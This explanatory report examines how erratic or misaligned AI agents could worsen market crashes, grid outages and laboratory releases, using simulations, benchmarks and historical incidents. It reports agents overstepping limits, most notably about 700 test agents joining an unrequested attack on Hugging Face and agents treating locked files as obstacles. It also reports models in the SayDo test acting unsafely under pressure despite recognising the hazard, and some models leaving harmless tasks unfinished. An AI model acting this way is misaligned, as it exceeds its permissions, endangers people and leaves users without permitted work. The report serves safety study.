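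Current use is a weak guide to how long this will last, and Breeden herself said it could change quickly. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, an April 2026 letter to Parliament, the Bank of England expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI. By October, 22% of firms had reported conditional autonomy, which suggests that the technology is used for more than research notes.

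### A model of AI-run wealth management

In an October 2026 paper, Kohli, an independent researcher, simulates how widespread use of financial agents could deepen a market fall. He focuses on what he calls the "agentic wealth layer", the agents that could manage savings for millions of ordinary clients. He wanted to know when they would have this effect and what would prevent it.

The simulated market contains 20 shares, with price movements drawn from real US data for 1990–2022. Each client has an agent that forms a view of the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents are sets of rules, not language models. In the basic version they manage 5% of the market, and one company's model serves about 80% of them, a figure based on its share of chatbot use. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile. Another 30% halve their holdings after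 a 15% loss and restore them once much of the loss has been recovered. The agents trade immediately, and clients consult them more often after large market moves.

If agents sell because prices have fallen, their selling pushes prices down further and triggers more selling. Kohli first analyses this with a simplified formula:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ)

Here κ (kappa), the "loop gain", is the further percentage fall that the agents' selling causes for each 1% drop in prices. If κ is 0.5, a 2% fall leads to another 1%, then 0.5%, and so on until the total reaches 4%, twice the initial fall. The total is 5 times the initial fall if κ is 0.8, and 20 times if it is 0.95. If κ is 1 or more, the formula gives no point at which the selling stops. κ rises with the agents' share of the market, the proportion of their money under selling rules, and the amount they sell for a given fall. It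 is lower in a deeper market, where the same sale moves the price less.

The feedback is much weaker in the full simulation. Kohli makes the price effect grow with the square root of the unabsorbed selling, a pattern researchers have found in real markets, so four times as much selling only doubles the fall. Even in a harsher variant with a proportional price effect and selling rules for every agent, the estimated loop gain reached just 0.06, which would enlarge an initial fall by about 6%. Most of the damage in the simulations therefore seems to come from many agents selling at once, with the feedback adding little.

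That damage is still considerable. Kohli reports that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own contribution to the market's fall exceeded 0.62% of the market's value when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These figures were roughly one and a half to two times as high as for a conventional automated adviser that reviewed each client monthly. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall deepened from about 40% to about 48%. In a replay of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the low was slightly less deep.

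Market-wide selling did not increase when more agents used the same model. The agents' views were so similar that, statistically, they behaved like about two independent investors, however many clients they had. But those views mostly led them to sell one company's shares and buy another's, which left the total invested much the same. Their risk rules triggered the market-wide selling, and these responded to the same volatility whichever model an agent used.

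Sharing a model mattered a great deal when the model went wrong. Kohli gave the agents that used one provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days, as a bad data source might. The error pushed the market down by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. This is the part of the study closest to the faulty update in the invented scenario. Using different providers clearly helped here, but it didn't help when the error reached all of them.

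*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical study, argues that adding more agents that share a model can't diversify away the risk from that model. This is compatible with Kohli's results, because a thousand copies of a mistaken model are no safer than ten. The study adds that if agents defer to one another more under stress, they can start to move together even without a shared shock. Kohli's simulation doesn't capture this danger, because its agents respond to prices and don't copy one another directly.

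He then tested remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the agents' contribution to severe falls |
|---|---|
| Spread clients evenly over ten model providers | No clear change |
| Tailor agents' views much more closely to each client | +6% |
| Add strong random noise to each agent's views | +12% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap the agents' total trading on days when it is very heavy | −35% |
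| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| Combine the last three | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Random noise made agents trade far more and left clients worse off by the equivalent of about 2% a year. Unpredictable agents can evidently still sell together if they share a risk rule. Of the single remedies, varied settings worked much better against selling triggered by volatility, while slower trading worked better against selling triggered by losses.

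Kohli also recommends using diverse models to reduce crowding into particular shares, but his results only weakly support this. Having ten equal providers reduced the price distortions from crowding by about 5% when agents held strong views, and made no clear difference otherwise. Tailoring views to each client reduced the distortions by 10% to 15%.

The simulation leaves out several things that could make a real crash worse or milder. It has no bonds, borrowed money or margin calls, so it can't show whether falling prices would make a clearing house fail. It also has no rival traders who might buy from the agents at a bargain or sell ahead of them. Each step lasts a day, which is too long to reproduce the flash crash. The agents' share of the market is assumed, because large-scale data on their trading don't yet exist. The results are better evidence about which safeguards to try than about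 the likely size of a future fall.

### Order limits, kill switches and trading halts

An *order limit* is a check that a broker's system makes before an order leaves the firm. It can reject an order that is too large, badly priced or a duplicate, and block all further orders once the firm's total exposure passes a threshold. At Knight, comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have revealed the fault. These checks work regardless of why the orders are bad, so they should stop an erratic agent as well as a broken program. They would do little about collusion at ordinary prices, or about forty firms that each sold within their own limits.

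A *kill switch* cuts off a program, or a whole firm, that has already gone wrong. Knight's engineers needed one, along with a rule for using it, because they spent the crucial minutes trying to diagnose a system that was still trading. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Breeden raised the possibility of a much broader version that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is running simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features of agents produce herding, and it can also use them to explore such guardrails.

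Stock markets already have *circuit breakers*, which automatically halt trading for everyone. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. These halts would have done little to stop Knight's program, which bought and sold nearly equal amounts and so was unlikely to pull the whole index down. In Kohli's main simulations, the agents' selling rarely triggered the 7% halt, and he concludes that market-wide halts are necessary but act late. His cap on agents' trading is meant to take effect earlier.

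A short halt can work very well when prices have fallen for no good reason. During the flash crash, the futures exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Individual firms' pauses made the fall worse that afternoon, because each system that shut itself off left fewer buyers for everyone else. A kill switch for AI agents could cause the same problem if the agents had become important buyers, or if it left them holding half-finished trades.

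Trading halts can also add to a panic when traders expect them. An investor who expects the market to close if it falls 7% has a reason to sell when it has fallen 5%, and that selling can trigger the halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made this argument in 1994. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days of trading, and regulators then suspended it. Chinese investors had other worries that week, so the rule may not have caused all of the selling, but the narrow gap between the two thresholds probably encouraged people to sell quickly. AI agents that knew the thresholds could react the same way, much faster than people.

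A trading halt helps least when people are selling because they need cash. It gives them time to check whether a rumour is false, but it doesn't postpone their margin payments. If they can't sell shares, they may sell bonds or withdraw deposits instead, which spreads the trouble to markets that are still open.

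## Power and water: how an erratic agent could cause a large outage

Power grid operators can't pause the system while they work out what has gone wrong, the way a financial exchange can halt trading, because generators have to produce nearly all electricity at the moment customers use it. Operators have to find and contain a fault while the grid keeps running.

### How people run a grid or a water plant

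A grid connects power plants to customers through high-voltage lines and substations. Operators in a control room adjust the plants' output to match demand. Their software, an *energy management system*, collects readings from across the network, raises alarms and sends commands. Some of it already adjusts generators automatically throughout the day.

Operators can't send power down a line of their choice. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that electricity divides among all the available paths, so when one line drops out, the others immediately pick up its share. Operators therefore follow the "N-1" rule, which requires that the system always be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to make the system able to survive another.

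Protective devices work separately from all this. A *protective relay* monitors the current or voltage at one piece of equipment and disconnects it if the reading becomes dangerous, often within a fraction of a second and without a command from the control room. Other relays cut off blocks of customers when demand exceeds supply, which keeps the rest of the system running. This is called *load shedding*.

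A water plant has similar software for its pumps, valves and chemical dosing. It also has *interlocks*, which block unsafe combinations of actions, such as adding chemicals when no water is flowing. Water operators usually have more time to respond than grid operators, because tanks of treated water can supply a town for hours. A failure in one town doesn't overload the next town's pipes.

The turbine that overheated in the invented opening example would normally have its own protection against high temperature. With that protection, the owner would have lost a night's output because of the confused agent, but probably not the turbine itself.

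### What AI does at utilities in 2026

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that utilities in the state use AI for facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. None of these uses requires the AI to switch a power line on or off or change a plant's settings. A bad outage forecast can still do harm, but only if a person or another program acts on it.

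New York's Public Service Commission decided in September that utilities must report on their AI systems twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). Officials worried about privacy and about models producing false information, though the commission's chairman said that some of the AI work had already benefited New Yorkers. Because the companies describe their own systems, the exercise seems closer to an inventory than to the audit described in Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

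The utilities must explain how they use AI and whether a model is generative or an older kind of machine learning. Their description of how they use it may show whether a system can act or only gives advice. Neither answer would necessarily show how many utilities depend on the same supplier, which matters more for a very large outage. Arizona began its own inquiry in March, when the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) asked electricity, gas and some water companies to take part.

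Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more worried about dependence. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, they argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the US grid, and that utilities and other operators are adopting it faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They warn that if an AI-enabled control system failed at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry."

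In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) agrees that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending their security monitoring. He runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But regulators in two states are still asking utilities for basic information, which suggests that they lack complete information too.

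The public evidence is therefore much better for AI that predicts and advises than for agents that operate equipment. The 2003 blackout suggests that AI that only advises can still do harm, even when a person makes the final decision, because one of the blackout's main causes was the failure of software meant to inform people.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

That afternoon, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. AI played no part. The joint US-Canadian task force found that at 15:05, about an hour before the collapse, the grid had been secure and could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

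The first error had already happened at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, where the alarm software stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 14:14. New data piled up behind it, and at 14:41 the computer running the software failed. A backup took over, but the program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reported that the bug was in a program compiled from four million lines of code.

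The operators heard no alarms, so they assumed all was well. Their screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, sometimes took as long as 59 seconds to refresh. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling but drew flat lines. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about the failed machines and had restarted the main one by 15:08. They checked that its programs were running but didn't ask the operators about the alarms, which were still not working.

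The alarm software had very limited access and couldn't open a switch or change a generator's output. But the operators relied on its alarms to know when to act, so the lack of alarms was enough to keep them from acting.

The *amplifier* was physical. Starting at 15:05, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines disconnected one after another when they touched trees that the company had let grow too tall. Their power moved to other lines, and smaller lines began to fail too. Shortly before 16:06, another major line disconnected, and the failure spread far beyond Ohio. Relays on some lines responded to the heavy load as if it were a short circuit and disconnected lines that had no fault. Within about six minutes, the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands, many of which lost power.

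*Recovery* failed during the hour when it would have been easiest. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly switched off, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it. As other warnings came in, the operators discounted them because of their outdated readings. The organisation that coordinated the region's utilities was also working partly with old data. Cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron might have kept the power on for the rest. But the Task Force found that FirstEnergy had no adequate automatic system for doing this when voltage fell, and hadn't shown that it could do it effectively by hand.

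Restoring power took longer. Some parts of the United States were without it for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The outage was enormous, but no region lost electricity for weeks.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which set the industry's standards, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations rather than to "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor. This view is useful for deciding what to repair, because FirstEnergy could probably have got through an afternoon without alarms if it had kept its trees shorter or been in the habit of believing reports from its neighbours. But the distinction between software failures and human decisions is harder to maintain once a utility hands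 some of those decisions to an agent.

### The same afternoon with an agent

Suppose a utility gives its operators an agent that reads every alarm and reports the ones that matter. On a hot afternoon a power line disconnects, and the agent correctly reports it. Ten minutes later, with 200 more alarms to summarise, it describes the same disconnection as a sensor fault. When an operator asks about the line, the agent recommends lowering the output of a nearby plant, then withdraws the advice in its next message.

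An agent's contradictory advice may be easier to spot than the software failure in 2003, which FirstEnergy's operators missed for over an hour despite many clues, including slow screens and a lack of alarms. An operator who notices a contradiction can go back to the raw readings. But checking takes up some of the 30 minutes, and if the agent is wrong only once, there is no contradiction to notice. A fluent explanation of why the line is healthy might also make it easier to dismiss a neighbour who calls to say that it isn't.

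Suppose the utility also lets the agent change settings during a disturbance, because people are too slow to approve every step. The agent raises a plant's output to support a weak part of the network. Later, like the confused plant agent, it forgets the reason and reverses the change while an operator is counting on that power. Each command is within the plant's normal range, so protective devices don't block it. The operator has to deal with both the original fault and the agent, much as Hochstein feared for cloud services.

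An erratic agent at a single utility would probably cause a local outage or none, because neighbouring utilities have spare capacity and their operators can see that something is wrong near the border. A blackout on the scale of 2003 would probably require other weaknesses too, as it did then.

The danger grows if many utilities buy the agent from one supplier. Say a region keeps enough spare generation to replace its largest plant, which produces 1,200 megawatts. If one utility's agent wrongly takes 150 megawatts out of service during a heatwave, the reserve easily covers it. If a faulty update leads the agents at twelve utilities to do the same, the region loses 1,800 megawatts, which is 600 more than the reserve. This could happen even if every utility followed the N-1 rule, because the rule assumes that the worst sudden loss will come from a single failure.

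According to the Task Force, some grid operators prepare for the loss of two lines at once where both hang from the same towers, since one lightning strike could disconnect both. A shared AI supplier is a similar common weakness, but it doesn't appear on a map of the network.

A shared supplier could also weaken the safeguard that came closest to working in 2003, a warning from another utility. American Electric Power could tell FirstEnergy about the line because it had its own working alarms. If both companies had relied on the same agent, and it consistently misread that kind of event, American Electric Power might have been wrong too. If the agent's errors varied instead, the two companies would have conflicting accounts and a reason to check. As with the forty plants in a heatwave, a mistake that every copy repeats is more likely to cause a very large outage, though erratic behaviour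 at one utility could still start the trouble or make it harder to fix.

### What the protective devices would stop

| The agent's error | What would act | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads a line | A relay disconnects the line | The power moves to other lines |
| Pushes a generator past its limits | The generator's own protection shuts it down | The region loses that generator, perhaps when it is short of power |
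| Takes too much generation out of service | Relays cut off blocks of customers | Those customers lose power, but the rest may keep it |
| Orders an unsafe combination of steps at a water plant | An interlock blocks the command | Little, if the agent can't change the interlock |
| Tells operators that a lost line is healthy | Nothing | The operators act on a false picture, or don't act |

Most of these devices protect equipment rather than the power supply. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line may save it from damage, but it also shifts the line's load onto neighbouring lines. This helped spread the 2003 blackout, but protecting the equipment probably also shortened it. Operators can restart a generator that shut down before it was damaged, while replacing a wrecked one may take months. The protective devices therefore make an outage of several days much more plausible than one of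 several months.

They can do this only if they stay independent of the agent. Many modern relays are small computers, and staff can change their settings remotely. An agent with the same permissions might treat a device that keeps interrupting its task as an obstacle, as the Cornell agents did with locked files. Nobody has reported an agent doing this at a utility, but the possibility is a good reason to keep the credentials for protective devices away from any agent that runs the plant.

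Government agencies have warned about something close to this. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, issued guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. *Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment. The risks listed in the guidance include models of an industrial process "drifting over time" and safety processes being bypassed.

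Drift here means that a model becomes less accurate because the equipment has changed and the model hasn't. For example, a model may accurately predict how a new pump behaves, then become less accurate as the pump wears. This is different from an agent straying from its instructions. Staff can detect drift by comparing the model's predictions with fresh measurements from the plant.

### Containment and lost skill

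Engineers have good reason to think they can contain a faulty agent. They design the grid assuming that equipment will fail without warning, and the N-1 rule applies whatever the cause. The Task Force attributes the rarity of large blackouts to "defense in depth", which means layers of planning, spare capacity, backup equipment and quick response. In 2003, it took a combination of software failure, overgrown trees, poor planning and weak coordination to get through those layers. Congress then made reliability standards mandatory, the Task Force's most important recommendation.

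This argument is strong for an agent that makes a single mistake at one company, but weaker for failures that several layers share. The Task Force noted that when several things fail in one area, the failures are likely to be connected. If one agent advised the operators, scheduled the tree-trimming and ran the planning studies, three layers that engineers had counted as separate would all depend on the same model.

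The other side worries most about the last link, recovery. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, adds a reason this could happen early. If employers merely assume that permanent automation is coming, they may stop training people, and the supply of skilled workers could collapse. A utility could then lack experienced operators before machines could fully replace them.

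An agent can weaken operators' skills without replacing them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to take over routine work and leave people with the rare emergencies, for which they then get less practice. Restarting a dead grid is an extreme example, because hardly anyone does it often enough to learn it on the job. Operators have to begin with the few generators that can start without outside power, then reconnect other plants and customers while keeping supply and demand balanced.

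The 2003 blackout supports part of this argument but also complicates it. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy's operators lacked adequate training for emergencies, long before AI could have contributed to the problem. Agents might make poor training worse, but they might also improve it, for instance by simulating difficult emergencies for trainees. Price and Pendleton and colleagues warn of a future danger, and their concern doesn't depend on agents being erratic. A perfectly reliable agent might erode operators' skills faster, since operators would have less reason to keep checking it.

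Recovery could also depend on whether operators can still reach the agent. Pendleton and colleagues point out that utilities and AI can depend on each other, because AI runs in data centres that need electricity and often water. Data centres have backup power, but a blackout could still cut the connection between a utility and a model running in another state. A cloud outage could also leave operators without the agent, even if there is no blackout. Operators who have planned for this and can work from the raw readings would lose only a convenience, but others may have to restart the grid without the tool they normally use to understand it.

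A utility can test before an emergency whether its operators can still restore power without the agent. Each year, it can switch the agent off during a simulated blackout and time how long the operators take to restore power. If the times get longer, the utility is becoming slower to recover from its worst outages, even if the agent is making everyday operations more efficient.

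## Biology and chemistry laboratories run by agents

Some laboratories handle material that is dangerous in itself. One small leak of a deadly enough microbe could kill many people, whereas an error at a bank or a utility has to spread through a large system before it can become a catastrophe. Most automated laboratories hold nothing that deadly.

### What automated laboratories do in 2026

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the results guide the next choice. AI developers' own research agents work only on computers, so they raise different problems. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and bake powders day and night in search of new materials. When a rack jams or a sample spills, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. People still decide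 what the laboratory should look for, and they have to check what it finds. A 2023 paper reporting dozens of new materials needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether they were new.

Two other projects have published more detail about who controls what. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a remotely operated Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory in Boston. They aimed to make a protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of several hundred tiny reactions, machines mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds, the cost per gram was 40% below the previous best.

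Software checked each of GPT-5's designs against a fixed list of ingredients and permitted volumes. People prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. When GPT-5 proposed ingredients that weren't on the list, staff decided which to buy and add. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that improving the procedure and handling the ingredients still required human oversight.

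Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto gave an agent a narrower job in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. Chemists prepared 28 small reactions. The agent chose the order in which to run them through an instrument that identifies chemicals, interpreted the results, and asked for repeats when a measurement looked wrong. Before it could start, a researcher had to approve its limits, including which samples it could use and how many measurements it could make, and separately switch on its permission to act. It could then take measurements without asking for approval each time, and it once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

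Software checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to run a sample before the researcher had given permission. Most of the others were duplicates or came when the instrument was busy.

The approved limits were easier for people to get around. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 measurements, the researcher raised the limit to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went straight into the record, skipping the approval step. Nothing went wrong, but the same shortcut could let through a more dangerous change. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks determine whether a request is allowed without assessing whether the chemistry is hazardous, and that they didn't test the emergency stop during the experiment.

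### Do models recognise laboratory hazards?

The best-known test is *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. For each scenario, a model has to list the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. Experts checked the questions and the reference answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, all now old. GPT-4o got about 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on that task, partly because it wrote longer lists of hazards. When the researchers made every model name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. A model can lose marks for leaving a minor hazard off its list, so a score of 70% doesn't mean it would cause an accident 30%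 of the time.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) later tested models on 164 laboratory tasks, asking them to spot hazards and plan safe actions using pictures from a robot's cameras. GPT-5.2 scored 54 out of 100 for overall safety, compared with 87 for trained people. In the more dangerous tasks, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk 33% of the time, compared with 23% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5.5% for people. The models often overlooked transparent glassware. Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring, which rewarded answers that matched those of human annotators.

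A model may recognize a hazard and still act. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), the newest test, compares what models say a robot should do with what they do when they control one in a simulator. It has eleven tasks, six of them in a laboratory. Each starts with an innocent request, such as putting away everything that needs to stay cold, but something in the scene makes it dangerous to carry out. One of the items may be a live bacterial culture when the only fridge is for chemicals. The safe response is to decline and tell someone. If the model declines, a simulated colleague insists up to three times without giving new information.

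The rate of unsafe actions across six models rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The whole increase came from three models with openly available weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. The two GPT models were also the most cautious on harmless tasks, leaving 20% and 28% of them unfinished when they controlled the robot.

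In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. Because it knew about the danger, its behavior is closer to misalignment than to a mistake under Google DeepMind's definition. But the model was deferring to a colleague, and that isn't a hidden goal. When Fable 5.2 controlled the robot, it acted on the original request in only 2 of 220 episodes, and in another 54 it gave way after the colleague insisted.

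Much of this behaviour is also consistent rather than erratic. Qwen acted unsafely 90% of the time, so it made the same choice on nearly every run. Fable's 25% is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model always acts unsafely on a quarter of the tasks, or that it acts unsafely on every task a quarter of the time. The first pattern would be much easier for a laboratory to find in testing. Alt ran each task ten times in each setting and released every episode, so another researcher could work out which pattern Fable followed.

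These simulations have a few deliberately chosen hazards, so the rates don't predict how often accidents would happen in real laboratories. They are still good evidence that passing a written safety exam is not enough to qualify a model to run equipment.

### The filter at Sverdlovsk

People have also caused deadly releases through ordinary lapses. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to the University of Texas Medical Branch, a maintenance worker had removed an air filter from a vent, and nobody had replaced it when production resumed the next morning.

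The release is better established than the story of the filter. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the facility, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock died farther along the same line. The best-known source for the filter story is Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet weapons programme, who did not run the military facility. In The National Interest's version, *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, a technician removed a clogged filter and left a note saying it needed replacing. PBS Frontline reported that the facility had never admitted Western inspectors, so the story remains hard to check.

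If the account is right, the first error required no skill or unusual access. The facility made weapons, but nobody intended this release. The number of deaths then clearly depended on the wind, which happened to be blowing away from most of the city. Alibekov told Frontline that the death toll could otherwise have reached hundreds of thousands, though that figure is a guess.

Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Meselson at first doubted that an accidental release was the cause, according to the National Security Archive, and his study appeared 15 years after the deaths. The outbreak didn't keep growing in the meantime because anthrax very rarely passes from one person to another, but an outbreak of a contagious microbe could have.

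### How an erratic agent could cause a release

Suppose an agent manages the samples at a laboratory that studies a dangerous, contagious microbe. Before a sample leaves the sealed area, staff treat it to kill everything in it and then test whether the treatment worked. The agent orders supplies, keeps the records and tells staff when a sample is ready to move.

One week the usual treatment product runs out, and the agent approves a substitute that doesn't work on this microbe. The test should reveal the problem, but the agent confuses two tubes with similar numbers and records one tube's clean result under the other's name. A final check would catch the error, but the agent drops it from the list while rearranging a busy day. A technician reads that the sample is safe and carries it to an ordinary bench.

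The agent in this example can cause harm without handling any samples, because it has the authority to declare them safe. The harm grows if the infection spreads from person to person. Recovery starts late because the record wrongly lists the sample as safe, so colleagues have no reason to suspect it if the technician falls ill.

A robot could make a similar mistake with its own gripper. *Labference* (2026), a test of robots in simulated laboratory work, points out that a robot can ruin a procedure by picking up the tube next to the one it needs, even if it handles that tube well. In its early weighing trials, some robot-control models successfully moved the wrong weight. A system that used a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but finished the task in only eight.

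The randomness of an erratic agent's errors limits the damage in finance and power, but it protects laboratories much less, because one escaped sample might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk depends on how often an agent makes a mistake and how many barriers a single mistake can get through.

If the treatment, the test and the final check each fail for one sample in 100, and the failures are independent, one sample in a million gets past all three still live. But if the same mix-up over a tube number causes both the test and the final check to fail, one in 10,000 does. A laboratory can keep the barriers separate by having a person, or software that doesn't rely on the agent's records, read the label again before anything leaves.

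### Why most automated laboratories could not do this

Mistakes in these two projects could have done little harm, mainly because of the materials. Ginkgo's machines were making a harmless fluorescent protein in reactions of 20 microlitres, less than a drop of water. The 28 reactions in Toronto totalled 5.6 millilitres, about a teaspoon. An agent that mislabelled every sample in either project could have ruined the results. An accident in a laboratory that uses flammable or toxic chemicals could injure staff or start a fire, but a chemical release that kills thousands takes an industrial quantity, like the tonnes of gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984.

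Microbes are different because a tiny amount can multiply, so biology laboratories match their *physical containment* to what they hold, on a scale of four biosafety levels. At the lower levels, staff handle relatively low-risk microbes with basic precautions. At the higher levels, they handle microbes in protective cabinets inside closed rooms, with airflow directed inward and filters on the exhaust. Zhou and colleagues left the highest level out of their test because such laboratories are rare and have exceptionally strict controls, so their scores don't measure how models would do where an error could be worst.

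Remotely operated biology laboratories may also be less common than people think. A forum post titled *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* warns that exaggerating the risk could alienate people whose help is needed for biosecurity. For now, agents that can make serious mistakes will rarely work in laboratories that hold dangerous microbes.

An exhaust filter stops spores whether a person or an agent released them. But people have to maintain it, and at Sverdlovsk the lapse reportedly happened during maintenance. An agent that schedules filter changes, or can mark one as done, has some control over the barrier meant to contain its mistakes. A pressure sensor that stops work when a filter is missing would be safer than relying on the agent's log.

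Software limits can help too. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a "syntax-to-safety gap", meaning a command can be correctly written and still be dangerous. It proposes simulating each step and checking it against fixed physical limits before any machine moves. This should work well for temperature or pressure, which sensors can measure. It would help less with a mislabelled tube, because the simulation would start from the wrong label.

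### Thin evidence, and the reports that are missing

There seems to be no public record of an agent in an automated laboratory causing a serious injury or releasing dangerous material. This is weak evidence of safety, because few agents have run laboratories and nobody systematically collects their failures. By comparison, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) drew on roughly 550 incidents involving coding agents. The closest equivalent for laboratories is a review, *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), which finds that agents most often fail by proposing steps the equipment can't carry out, such as dispensing a liquid that clogs. Those failures mostly waste time and materials.

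Nobody has a good figure for human error to compare agents with either. In *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim surveyed 60 biosafety officers and describes accidents as a normal part of laboratory science whose frequency is unclear because of how laboratories report them. The published data therefore couldn't show whether an agent is already more careful than a tired technician.

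A useful reporting system would have to count near misses, because serious releases are too rare to learn from quickly. It would also need to count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Even the amount of work done can be hard to establish. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates for the GPT-5 project, while OpenAI reports 580. Laboratories run by people should report in the same way, so that anyone can compare them with laboratories run by agents.

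Each report should include the model and its version, the commands it sent, any checks that blocked them, and any limits that people changed. Liu and colleagues propose a single log covering sample preparation, instruments, the agent's choices and human interventions. For an incident like the mislabelled tube, part of that log should come from sensors or barcode readers whose records the agent can't edit. If the laboratory also saves the information the agent had just before the error, engineers can replay the decision in a simulator to see whether the agent makes the same mistake every time. Details that could help someone misuse a dangerous microbe can go to a regulator in confidence, while the number of incidents and their causes are published.

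## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: a case between error and scheming

The incident began at OpenAI on 8 July 2026. Over the next five days, about 700 agents from a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Few agent incidents are as well documented. Investigators later read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

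Two accounts of the break-in appeared on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation.

### What happened

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each task named a program and one flaw in it, and the agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the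 attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some tasks had no solution because the named flaw gave no route to the flag. The test's designers hadn't intended this, but they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

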